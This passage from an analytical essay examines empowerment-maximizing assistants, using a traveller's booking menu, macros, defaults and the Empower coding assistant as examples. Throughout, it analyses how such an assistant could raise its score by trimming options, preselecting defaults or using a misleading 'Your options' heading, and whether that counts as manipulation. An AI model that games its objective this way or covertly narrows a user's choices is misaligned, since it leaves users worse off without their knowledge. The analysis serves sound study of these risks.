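Counting options overvalues near-duplicates. Exact duplicates add nothing to empowerment, but a window seat and an aisle seat lead to slightly different results. If the assistant's model distinguishes them, a menu of six seats on the same train counts as six options, the same as a menu of six different journeys. Goal-counting power also treats all mistakes alike, so getting a window seat instead of the aisle seat a traveller wanted counts as a complete failure, just like ending up at the wrong airport.

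The economist Amartya Sen held that the value of the options must count. *Spontaneous Economic Order* (2012) lists him with David Kreps and Tjalling Koopmans among those who think that any judgement of how much freedom a set of options offers must consider the person's preferences. On this view, six seats on the train may be all the traveller needs if she wants the train, and of no use if she wants the bus. Six uncomfortable places to spend the night don't make her freer than one train home just because there are more of them. This seems right, but an assistant can't apply it without some idea of her preferences.

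We can avoid both counting and valuing options by saying that a menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains everything on the other menu and more. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, use this comparison for voting rules and for ways of allocating goods. For rules under which nobody gains by misreporting what they want, they find that (under a mild condition on preferences) one rule never leaves a person worse off than another if and only if her menu under it always includes everything on her menu under the other. By this standard, any six of the traveller's options offer less freedom than all twenty, so the assistant could no longer count the shorter menu as an improvement. Two different menus of six, such as the six seats and the six journeys, are unranked rather than tied, because neither contains the other. However, the result assumes that people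 always get the best option on their menu, and the Boltzmann chooser sometimes doesn't.

Other measures compare the options with one another. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, examine one that groups similar options together and counts the fewest groups needed. By this measure, a new left-wing party adds to voters' choice if the existing parties are all centrist or right-wing, but not if there are already four much like it. The six seats count as one group, and the six journeys as six.

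This measure can only treat two options as similar or not. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, allow for degrees by giving each attribute a weight. The diversity of a set is the total weight of all attributes that at least one member has:

diversity(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over every attribute A that some member of S has

Each attribute counts once, however many members share it, so a near-duplicate adds only the value of what is new about it. *Diversity*, a handbook chapter by Nehring and Puppe, gives the example of whales and rhinoceroses. Because both are mammals, their combined diversity value is less than the sum of their separate values. If whales and sharks share no relevant attribute, their combined value equals that sum.

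For the table, suppose that each different journey has a weight of 1 and the particular features of each seat or ticket have a weight of 0.05.

| Measure | Six seats on one train | Six different journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 6 | 6 |
| Goal-counting power at β = 2, one goal per outcome | 1.09 bits | 1.09 bits |
| Groups of similar options | 1 | 6 |
| Total weight of attributes | 1.3 | 6.3 |
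| Value to the traveller | depends on what she wants | depends on what she wants |

A goal may be any set of states, so a designer could make goal-counting power behave like the attribute measure by adding broad goals such as "home tonight" or "somewhere to sleep". For a person who makes no mistakes, the sum inside the logarithm is then Nehring and Puppe's formula, with the goals as attributes and every weight equal to 1. The sum rises when a menu covers a new broad goal. An uneven list of goals can skew the score, but a careful choice of broad goals would at least stop the assistant from filling the menu with seats.

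A diverse menu is most useful when a similar option is nearly as good as the one a person had in mind. Suppose the traveller's options fall into five groups of four, and any option from the right group will do. At β = 2, she picks a suitable option 65% of the time, whether she chooses from the full list or from a menu with one option per group, so the assistant can remove fifteen options without making her worse off. But if she needs a train that arrives before eight, a menu with one train, one bus and a hotel may be much worse than a menu of six trains.

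Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. Bossert and colleagues suggest relying on objective judgement or social norms rather than individual opinion, so the assistant wouldn't have to learn the traveller's own view. But the assistant would then ignore her view even if she had a reason to care about a difference that most people don't notice.

Setting the weights is also a large task, because n options have 2^n − 1 possible attributes, which is 1,048,575 for twenty options. Comparing options in pairs would require at most 380 numbers, but Nehring and Puppe show that pairs are enough only if the attributes don't form a loop. The attributes of travel options easily do. Among an expensive train tonight, a cheap bus tonight and a cheap train tomorrow, each pair shares an attribute that the third option lacks. The first two share their arrival day, the bus and the second train share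 their price, and the two trains share their means of transport.

### Weighting goals by how likely they are

A more direct repair is the compromise that Heitzig and Potham sketch, in which the assistant weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it:

I = log2 Σ q(g) · C(g)^ζ

Here q(g) is the assistant's current estimate of the probability that the traveller has goal g. Suppose it assigns 12% to each of six ways of getting home tonight and 2% to each of the other fourteen. At β = 2 the best menu consists of the six likely options, so someone who wants one of the others, such as the night bus, still has no chance of getting it. If the estimates are right, the traveller gets what she wants 43% of the time, compared with 28% from the full list and 18% from six options picked at random. This is the first version of the assistant in which cutting the list helps her on average, and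 it helps because the assistant is inferring goals again.

Heitzig and Potham intend the shift towards estimated goals to be gradual, but the content of a menu may change all at once. With equal weights, every menu of six options ties, so even a slight difference in weights decides among them. If the assistant bases 1% of each weight on its estimates and 99% on equal treatment, a strict maximizer picks the same six options as it would if it relied entirely on the estimates. Only an assistant that maximizes softly would change the menu gradually.

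The risks of goal inference also return. Du and colleagues compared goal inference with empowerment in a simulation where four heavy blocks enclosed a person and the assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant inferred her goal from two candidates and neither was the true one, she reached her goal in 55% of trials. In the failures, the assistant had moved a block onto her goal or left one there. An assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded every time. Du and colleagues see this as a reason to combine the methods, since switching to empowerment would have moved the block away. On a trimmed menu, however, maximizing empowerment is what leads the assistant to hide the night bus.

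Trimming the menu also makes it harder to learn what the traveller wants. Suppose the assistant starts with no idea which of twenty options she wants, shows her six, and sees her pick the train. If it knows that she errs with β = 2, it should infer an 18% chance that she wanted the train and a 70% chance that she wanted an option it hadn't shown her. If she had picked the train from the full list, the chance that she wanted it would be 28%. An assistant that simply takes her pick as her goal will give the train more weight next time, and she can't correct it by picking an option it has hidden.

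## Macros and defaults

So far, the traveller has made a single choice from each menu, but most tasks involve several. To rebook a trip, she may have to choose the day, the means of transport, the type of ticket and what happens to her luggage. An assistant can save her some of this work with a macro, which makes several choices in one tap, or a default, which takes effect if she doesn't choose. Both are useful because people can't think every choice through. But an assistant that models this limit can also raise its score with macros or defaults that make some outcomes harder to reach, or impossible.

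### Why people treat different situations alike

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, start from someone who meets various situations w and picks an action a in each. The action is worth U(w, a) to her. She would do best by working out the right response to every situation, but that takes thought. They measure the amount of thought by I(W; A), the mutual information between her situation and her action. She then maximizes

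average U(w, a) − (1/β) · I(W; A)

so information is cheap when β is high and expensive when it is low. The solution is

p(a|w) = p(a) · e^(β·U(w,a)) / Z(w)

where p(a) is how often she takes action a across all situations, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p(a) is the same for every action, this is the Boltzmann chooser from the earlier sections. Otherwise, p(a) pulls each choice towards what she usually does.

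When β = 0, the exponential equals 1 for every action, so p(a|w) = p(a) and she responds to every situation the same way. This is the extreme case of an abstraction, a coarse category of things a person treats as the same.

Effective empowerment can also be zero well above β = 0. Suppose a commuter is better off taking the train four mornings out of five and the bus on the fifth, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With two such options, the formula implies that she stops checking which is right once one of them is right at least e^β / (e^β + 1) of the time. At β = 3 that threshold is about 95%, so she checks each morning. At β = 1 it is 73%, so she takes the train every day without checking. Like the person who always presses the red button, she then has zero bits of effective empowerment. An assistant could remove the bus from her app without lowering that score, and she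 might not notice until the trains stopped running and she needed the bus.

Genewein and Braun give an example in which the single response isn't the best one for any situation. One action is worth 1 in the first of two tasks and nothing in the second, another is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 0.7 in both. Their simulated decision-maker picks the best action for each task when β is 100 and always picks the compromise when β is 1. As β falls, the change happens abruptly at about 1.8.

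Between these extremes, people can sort situations into groups. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) simulates a shop's recommender system that sees which of thirteen items a customer has bought and suggests another. The ideal suggestion, such as coffee capsules for a coffee machine, is worth 3, the best-seller in the same category 2.2, and the best-seller in the broader department 1.6. If all thirteen items sell equally often, ideal suggestions require 3.7 bits of information about the purchase, category best-sellers about 2 bits, and department best-sellers about 1. At β = 1.3, the system suggested the category's best-seller for all but three of the items.

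The groups depend on what the decision-maker wants. In another simulation by Genewein and colleagues, an animal with little processing capacity learns to tell predators from prey, but not small prey from medium-sized prey, because it has no capacity left to hunt them differently. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (2017) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, where limited processing capacity also produces coarser and finer levels of description.

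A person who simplifies for herself drops the distinctions that matter least to her. An assistant that doesn't infer her goals can't tell which those are, and may group together two trips she would never have confused.

### Chunks and habits in experiments

Evidence suggests that people simplify in roughly this way. Psychologists use the term "policy compression" for adopting a simpler rule for matching actions to situations, and they measure the rule's complexity by the same I(W; A). Lai (2024), in *Policy compression*, reports experiments in which people reduced their mental load by chunking, or joining several actions into one unit. Chunking made their rules simpler without reducing their reward.

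*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* covers three further tasks. People favoured actions they used often in other situations, as the p(a) term predicts, and their rules became simpler under time pressure. Models without a capacity limit couldn't explain the results. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* connects the theory to an older finding, the Hick–Hyman law, which relates response times to the number of available actions.

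The exact form of the cost is less certain. In the formula, the cost rises by the same amount with each additional bit. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a quadratic cost, which rises by more with each bit, fitted people's behaviour best. If they are right, an assistant that assumed a linear cost would misjudge how much complexity a person is willing to handle, even if it had estimated her β correctly in simpler tasks.

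Chunking also has a drawback when circumstances change. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* notes that researchers often define an action chunk as a sequence that runs regardless of what happens along the way. A macro can work like this too. If the traveller books step by step, she can stop when she sees that the price has doubled, but a macro that doesn't check the price will buy the ticket. Klyubin and colleagues' original measure of empowerment doesn't capture this drawback. It treats a sequence of n actions as one message chosen at the start, so being able to change course halfway doesn't raise the score.

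In these experiments, people formed the chunks and habits themselves, and they can usually undo such a chunk by going back to the separate steps. They can undo an assistant's macro this way only if the assistant has left the separate steps available.

### Five questions or three macros

This example is invented, and no published experiment has tested it. A booking form asks a traveller five yes-or-no questions: whether to leave tonight, go by train, buy a refundable ticket, check a bag, and share her location with the carrier. Her answers are the primitive actions, the smallest choices available before the assistant groups or removes any. Together they allow 2^5 = 32 outcomes, or 5 bits.

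The assistant models her as a capacity-limited person who makes only one decision. It expects her to answer the first question and leave the other four at their defaults, which gives her two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. It therefore replaces the form with three buttons, "Fast", "Cheap" and "Flexible", each of which fixes all five answers. The modelled person can pick any of the three, so her score rises to log2 3, or 1.58 bits. The score of someone who would have answered all five questions drops from 5 bits to 1.58.

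The table assumes neither person makes mistakes, so each score is the logarithm of the number of outcomes she can reach. "Success" is the chance that she gets exactly what she wants if she is equally likely to want any of the 32 outcomes.

| What the assistant offers | Score, one decision | Success, one decision | Score, all five | Success, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five questions | 1 bit | 6% | 5 bits | 100% |
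| Three macros instead | 1.58 bits | 9% | 1.58 bits | 9% |
| Three macros beside the questions | 1.58 bits | 9% | 5 bits | 100% |

If the model of a user is accurate, the macros help her somewhat. But the model may be accurate when she is in an airport at midnight and wrong the next morning, when she has time to answer everything.

The result also depends on "one decision" meaning one selection from whatever is on the screen, because a strict limit of 1 bit would also limit her choice among the three buttons. If she could choose which of the five questions to answer, she would have six possible outcomes (the default trip, or that trip with one answer changed), or 2.58 bits. The assistant would then need at least seven macros to improve on the form. Two designers could both say she can make one decision and still build assistants that treat her quite differently.

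Any three different outcomes score equally well, for the same reason that menus of equal length tie. In 3,680 of the 4,960 ways to choose three outcomes out of 32, or 74%, all three macros have the same answer to at least one question, so the traveller has no choice on that question. For example, "Fast", "Cheap" and "Flexible" might all share her location with the carrier. She would see three different trips, with no sign on the screen that there had been a fourth or fifth question.

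The assistant can avoid these problems by adding the macros and keeping the form. Nobody loses an outcome, and the person who makes one decision still gets her three buttons. However, an assistant that scores only the modelled person's empowerment gains nothing by keeping the form, because that person gets 1.58 bits either way.

If the model allows for the traveller's mistakes, the assistant even has a reason to remove the form. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.39, where the menu-size formula (with ζ = 2) gives a menu size of exactly three. The three macros then score 0.42 bits. A fourth button, "Answer the questions myself", gives her one more thing to press by mistake. If the assistant expects her to get nothing useful from the form, the button lowers the score to −0.03 bits. Even if the assistant expects the form to produce a fourth outcome as reliably as the macros produce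 theirs, the score falls to 0.39 bits. But the same button is worth 3.4 bits for someone who would fill in the form.

### Empower, an assistant that writes the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents Empower, a method for training a large language model to assist programmers, and tests it with real users. The assistant suggests how the code might continue, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. This is much like the case in which macros appear beside the primitive actions. Empower aims to have the assistant write the routine parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

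To find these places, the method uses the surprise of a piece of text, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks how likely the actual continuation was, given only the text before the cut. It then selects the longest continuation whose surprise stays below a threshold η (eta):

i* = the largest i with −log π(next i tokens | text so far) < η

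A token is a word or fragment of a word, and π is the probability a pretrained language model assigns. The same model, before this training, is both the estimator and the starting point for the assistant. The assistant learns to produce the selected text and then stop. Nobody has to rate its suggestions or say what the programmer was trying to do.

The effective empowerment of the programmer's next token can't exceed the token's entropy, which is its average surprise. If everyone would type the same thing, the programmer has almost no influence by typing it herself, so the assistant may as well type it.

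The bound works in only one direction, so an unpredictable token can still be trivial, like the name of a variable, and the assistant will stop there although nothing depends on it. A predictable token can also matter a great deal to the few people who would have typed something else. For example, nearly everyone may tick the box that shares their location, and the method would treat ticking it as routine.

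The developers trained their assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Another language model wrote these solutions, although the developers designed the method for text written by humans. They then ran simulations in which a language model played the programmer. In one simulation, this programmer solved 28% of the problems with Empower and 16% with an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens per suggestion. However, it accepted 32% of Empower's suggestions and 54% of the other assistant's. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence of useful help, as the developers also note.

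The user study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. The assistants were Empower and the same language model without the training, the latter limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
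| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 | not reported |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | not reported |

The preference corresponds to 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. Participants deleted fewer characters from Empower's suggestions, but those suggestions were about half as long, so participants may not have deleted a smaller share of the suggested text.

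The results support the claim that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. They don't show that empowerment was the reason, since the study didn't include an assistant that was equally brief for some other reason. They also don't show whether the assistant helped participants solve the problem more often, changed how they solved it, or made their programs more alike. Nobody measured participants' empowerment or recorded what they would have written without a suggestion. Participants had already spent 25 minutes on the problem before they saw any suggestions, so many had probably made their main decisions by then. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who see a suggestion before they have decided what to do.

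### Small choices inside a likely completion

The developers say the training text is what the model "is confident every human would write". Their simulations used η = 0.32, which by the paper's formula selects text with a cumulative probability above 2^−0.32, or about 80%.

Suppose a passage contains five choices, and 96% of people make each one the same way. If the choices are independent, the whole passage has a probability of 0.96^5, or 82%, so it passes, but 18% of people would have made at least one choice differently. If the choices aren't independent, fewer people disagree, perhaps only 4%, but they disagree with the whole passage. These are the people with unusual aims, whom an assistant that doesn't guess goals should serve especially well.

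Measuring surprise across the whole passage protects people more than checking each choice separately. A rule that accepted any choice that at least 80% of people would make could accept five in a row, even though only 33% of people would make all five. But Empower restarts its count with each suggestion. After ten suggestions with five such choices each, 87% of people would have made at least one choice differently.

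The user study used a much looser threshold, η = 4, because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. By the same formula, this selects text with a probability of just over 6%. Five choices would pass together if only 58% of people agreed with each one, even though 93% of people would have differed on at least one. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the estimator isn't given the programming task and can assign a low probability to text that almost everyone would write for it.

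A good reply to all of this is that the programmer can reject any suggestion and still write every program she could have written before. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table in the booking form example, where nobody loses an outcome. Empower also stops when the next step is hard to predict, which leaves the most open decisions to her. Participants rejected more than nine out of ten suggestions, so they weren't accepting whatever appeared.

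The reply is weaker when a choice is easy to miss in an otherwise correct suggestion, because a person has to notice the choice before she can reject it. The reply also depends on the assistant making suggestions rather than acting. The developers expect the method to be useful for navigating an application, and they mention uses where the assistant would take predictable actions automatically. The traveller's assistant might then fill in all five answers and submit the form. If the carrier doesn't allow changes, she can't reject the result.

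### Defaults as borrowed habits

Genewein and Braun use "default- or prior-behavior" to describe the starting distribution in their formula, before the person has looked at her situation. In their theory, the best starting distribution is p(a), the average of what she does anyway. An assistant that sets a default replaces this distribution with its own choice. Applying the theory to preset defaults is an analogy, because the experiments on policy compression concerned people's own frequent actions, but it makes the effect easy to calculate.

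Suppose the traveller chooses between a refund and a voucher, the one she wants is worth 1 and the other 0, and β is 1. Without a default, she picks the one she wants with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%. Now the assistant preselects the voucher, and this shifts her starting distribution to 90:10. If she wants the refund, her chance of picking it is

0.1 · e / (0.1 · e + 0.9) = 23%

If she wants the voucher, her chance of getting it rises to 96%. The default works like a bonus of ln 9, or 2.2, on the value of the voucher, so it matters less when more is at stake. If the refund were worth 5 more than the voucher, she would pick it 94% of the time despite the default. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the effect of habit does not depend on the stakes. If she follows habit 80% of the time, and her habit is to take the voucher, her chance of getting the refund can never exceed 20%. The 90:10 split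 is only an illustration, since how strongly real people follow defaults is an empirical question.

Under this default, channel capacity stays at 1 bit because both options are still available. If she wants each of them half the time, effective empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.57, because she now keeps the voucher 86% of the time. Goal-counting power with ζ = 2 falls from 0.10 to −0.03 bits. This measure favours reliable control, but the gain for the voucher is too small to make up for the loss on the refund. So an assistant that maximizes goal-counting power has no reason to set this default.

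It might with a longer list. The table compares no default with a default that gets 90% of the starting distribution, with the rest split equally among the other options. "Success" is the chance that she gets what she wants if she is equally likely to want any option.

| Options | β | Score, no default | Score, 90% default | Success, no default | Success, 90% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 bits | −0.03 bits | 73% | 60% |
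| 20 | 2 | 0.65 bits | 0.00 bits | 28% | 9% |
| 20 | 1 | −1.67 bits | −0.11 bits | 13% | 6% |

In the last row, the default raises the score by more than 1.5 bits but halves her chance of getting what she wants. A default that she always keeps would leave one certain outcome, which scores 0 bits. So if her free choice scores below zero, a strong enough default will raise the score. With ζ = 2 and k equally easy options, her free choice scores below zero whenever β is below ln(1 + √k), which is 0.88 for two options and 1.70 for twenty.

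An assistant that can shorten the list would score higher still, since a menu of two options scores 0.10 bits at β = 1. But a company or a regulator might require it to keep all twenty options on the screen. The assistant could comply and still get most of the same increase in its score by setting a default.

Defaults can also affect what a method like Empower treats as routine. Suppose people want the refund and the voucher equally often. Without a default, each has a probability of 50% and a surprise of 1 bit, which is above the threshold of 0.32, so the assistant stops and lets the person decide. With the voucher preselected, people keep it 86% of the time. An estimator trained on these choices would give the voucher a surprise of only 0.21 bits, so the assistant would fill it in.

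## Simplifying, nudging, framing and manipulating

An assistant can change where the traveller ends up by shortening a list, preselecting a voucher or filling in a form for her. A timetable that lists the fastest train first can do the same, and few people would object to that. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have several terms for shaping another's choices, and which term fits often depends on why the options are arranged as they are, as well as how. The most neutral term is "simplifying", which means leaving out or grouping options so that choosing takes less effort, whether or not the person gains from it.

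### Five menus

Suppose the assistant shows the traveller six of her twenty options. It could arrive at the six in any of these ways:

- Open shortlist: She asked for trips that arrive before noon and cost less than 100 euros. The assistant shows the six that qualify, and one tap opens the full list.
- Closed shortlist: The assistant shows the same six and tells her that it has applied her criteria, but she can't open the full list.
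- Random menu: The screen has room for six options, so the program draws six at random.
- Commission menu: The assistant shows the six options that pay the booking site the most.
- Empowerment menu: The assistant shows six options because that length gives her the highest measured empowerment. Chance decides which six.

The random, commission and empowerment menus all appear under the heading "Your options". The screen doesn't show the other fourteen options, and she has no other way to find out about them. If all three menus happened to contain the same six options, she would see the same screen and presumably make the same choice. Anyone who judges a menu only by its effect on her would then have to treat the three alike. Most accounts of manipulation don't treat them alike, because the influencer's aim also matters.

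### Nudges and frames

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of a nudge. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe it as any change made to the setting of a decision in order to influence that decision. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, specify that a nudge doesn't change economic incentives or reduce choice. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level is nudging customers, but one who stops selling cake isn't, because that removes an option.

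The open shortlist can be a nudge, because the traveller may well take one of the six options shown but can reach the rest with one tap. The other four menus can't be nudges, because they take options away. A preselected voucher also counts as a nudge if the traveller can easily switch to the refund.

How easy the full list has to be to reach is a matter of degree. If people had to go through four screens and a phone call to see it, the list would still exist, but the arrangement would be closer to what Sunstein calls "sludge", deliberately making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from taking it.

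Framing changes the description of an option but not the option itself. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made such effects famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon describing an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

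None of the five menus is an example of framing in this strict sense, because they differ in what the traveller can choose or what she knows. Even the headings "Your options" and "6 of 20 options" don't present the same facts, because the first omits the total number of options. But an assistant could add framing to any of the menus, for example by calling the most expensive ticket "Flexible". If the wording draws everyone towards one option, it affects the score in the same way as a default.

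### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence. In their view, someone manipulates a person by intentionally and covertly influencing her decision, targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it if she tried.

The commission menu fits this definition because the booking site intends to influence what she buys, hides that it is doing so, and relies on her habit of taking a list at face value. The random menu is equally hidden, but nobody is trying to influence her with it. The closed shortlist restricts her openly, and she may resent it as she would resent coercion. But it isn't coercion in the strict sense, which leaves a person only one acceptable choice, because she has six.

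Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that influence doesn't have to be hidden to be manipulative. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing. Klenk also thinks that hidden influence isn't always manipulative, because a patient may simply fail to notice what a nurse does during an operation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that it misses guilt trips.

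The philosopher Robert Noggle's account covers Janice more easily. In 1996 he defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. Beliefs fall short when they are false, guilt falls short when it doesn't suit the situation, and attention falls short when it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. A menu can cause both a false belief and misplaced attention. A traveller who sees six seats on one train may wrongly believe that she has no other way home, and may spend her time comparing window and aisle seats.

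Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's theory as centred on the influencer because it requires the influence to be intentional. The random menu therefore doesn't count as manipulation, even though it leaves her with the same false belief as the commission menu. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory to cover pressure. In the wider version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a weak-willed choice.

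A third test, from Sunstein, is whether the influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The open shortlist does, because the traveller set the criteria and can check the result. With the commission menu, she can reflect on the six options, but nothing prompts her to consider why she is seeing those six. Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against some forms of it.

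### Domination

In the philosopher Philip Pettit's political theory, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to answer to her interests as she sees them. He dominates her even if he never uses that power or influences her in any way. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill.

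If the traveller can see only what the assistant shows her, the company that runs it could remove any option tomorrow without asking her. This is true of the random, commission and empowerment menus, and also of the closed shortlist, although she has some control over the shortlist if she can change its criteria. The empowerment menu follows a consistent rule, but the rule is still arbitrary in Pettit's sense because it doesn't depend on what she wants. By contrast, the button on the open shortlist lets her check the company's selection and bypass it.

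The table applies these ideas to the five menus, leaving out framing because none of them involves it.

| Menu | Nudge | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Domination (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open shortlist | Yes, if it is meant to guide her | No | No | No | No |
| Closed shortlist | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless she can change the criteria |
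| Random | No | No, because nobody intends it | No, because nobody intends it | No, because nobody is trying to influence her | Yes |
| Commission | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empowerment | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

Domination is the only one of these notions that clearly applies to the empowerment menu, but it is broad. Travel agents and search engines have long had this kind of power, and the notion applies equally to a random menu and a greedy one. It helps explain why a person should be able to bypass the menu, but it doesn't show whether anyone has wronged her by choosing its contents.

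### Why the empowerment menu might not be manipulation

The assistant has no preference about which option the traveller picks. Every menu of six options has the same score, and so does every choice from them if only this one decision counts. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do, but this assistant isn't trying to get the traveller to do anything in particular.

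Looser definitions still require such an aim. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a person can manipulate someone without knowing it, and that recklessness about the method can be enough, but that the manipulator must still be trying to get the other person to do what she wants.

The empowerment menu can also reasonably be called a restriction. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves the options alone and distorts how she decides. The assistant removes fourteen options but doesn't interfere with her reasoning about the other six. If the assistant's model is right, she reasons about those six more reliably.

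This last point suggests a further defence. Susser and colleagues judge whether a nudge is manipulative partly by whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct one, and the assistant could be said to correct one, since it shortens the list because people make mistakes with long lists. But with β = 2, the traveller gets what she wants less often from a random six than from the full list, so shortening doesn't correct the weakness overall. The defence would succeed for an assistant that sorted the list, since sorting reduces her mistakes without creating new failures.

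### Why it might be

The assistant says nothing false, but a true statement can still mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend from taking a flight by telling him about real recent crashes. The heading "Your options" is true of the six options, but most people would take it to mean there are no others.

Removing options can also be a way of manipulating people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Joel Rudinow, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward makes a police officer believe he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man has manipulated her without changing any of her beliefs about him, by arranging her situation. If that is manipulation, Raz's distinction doesn't clear the assistant. (The man did want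 a particular result, though, which the assistant doesn't.)

In an earlier article, *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) describe manipulation more broadly, as the "covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". This description suits trimmed menus, because a traveller who can no longer choose the night bus, and doesn't know it, has lost some of that power.

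The best support comes from Klenk's own account, in which a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons to do, think or feel what the manipulator wishes. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he dropped the word because it made people think of lazy manipulators rather than scheming ones. He now calls his theory the indifference view. He applies it to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They choose a story because it signals membership, regardless of whether it gives readers a reason to believe anything.

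The assistant likewise chose the empowerment menu for its score, without considering whether it contains what matters to this traveller. On Klenk's account, manipulation requires this kind of indifference, but the manipulator must also want the other person to do, think or feel something. Whether the assistant wants any such thing depends on what we count as its aim.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

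Carroll and colleagues address this problem by asking about the system's training and behaviour, so they don't need a theory of its mind. They focus on manipulation that no designer intended and propose four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. The system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its action to its reward. With goal-counting power, the menu affects what the traveller would pick under each possible goal, and those hypothetical picks determine the score, so they are on such a path. Her actual pick isn't if the assistant scores only the present choice, but it is if the assistant also counts her later power, because a refund leaves her more options tomorrow than a non-refundable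 ticket does. So an assistant that plans ahead has an incentive to influence what she picks, and the first argument in its defence no longer holds.

An incentive to change what people believe is, on its own, weak evidence of manipulation. A program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more has such an incentive, and would be useless without it. A system can also fail to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training.

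Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. They report several ways to make this precise, which give different answers for the empowerment menu.

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. An assistant that strictly maximizes its score therefore intends to show a menu of six options. If a softly maximizing assistant happens to show ten, it doesn't intend that menu, because six would have scored higher.

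Under Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. Suppose the result is that the traveller can't take the night bus. The assistant had alternatives, and its model shows the bus as unattainable. Removing only the bus from the full list raises her score from 0.65 to 0.69 bits, so the assistant benefits compared with offering every option. But removing any other single option would raise the score just as much, so the assistant gains nothing from the missing one being the bus.

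Kenton and colleagues suggest a test that an auditor could run, in which something counts as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. If the auditor changes the assistant's model so that the traveller never makes mistakes, the assistant restores the full list. By this test, the assistant shortens the list intentionally, although which options it removes is accidental.

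The third criterion, covertness, is how unaware a person is of the ways the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is high for the empowerment menu, but a designer could lower it by changing the heading to "6 of 20 options". Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. On their view, the menu would no longer be manipulation if it had an honest heading. But she still couldn't take the night bus unless the heading prompted her to look for it elsewhere.

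They mention a related problem with search engines. If a user relies on the results she sees, and the engine hides some to meet its own objectives, it could be said to exert coercive power over her. The empowerment menu fits that description, even though its objective is supposed to be the user's own power.

Carroll and colleagues report a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Compared with the full list, the empowerment menu harms a traveller who wants an option it leaves out and helps one who wants an option it includes. On average it harms travellers, because it lowers their chance of getting what they want from 28% to 18%.

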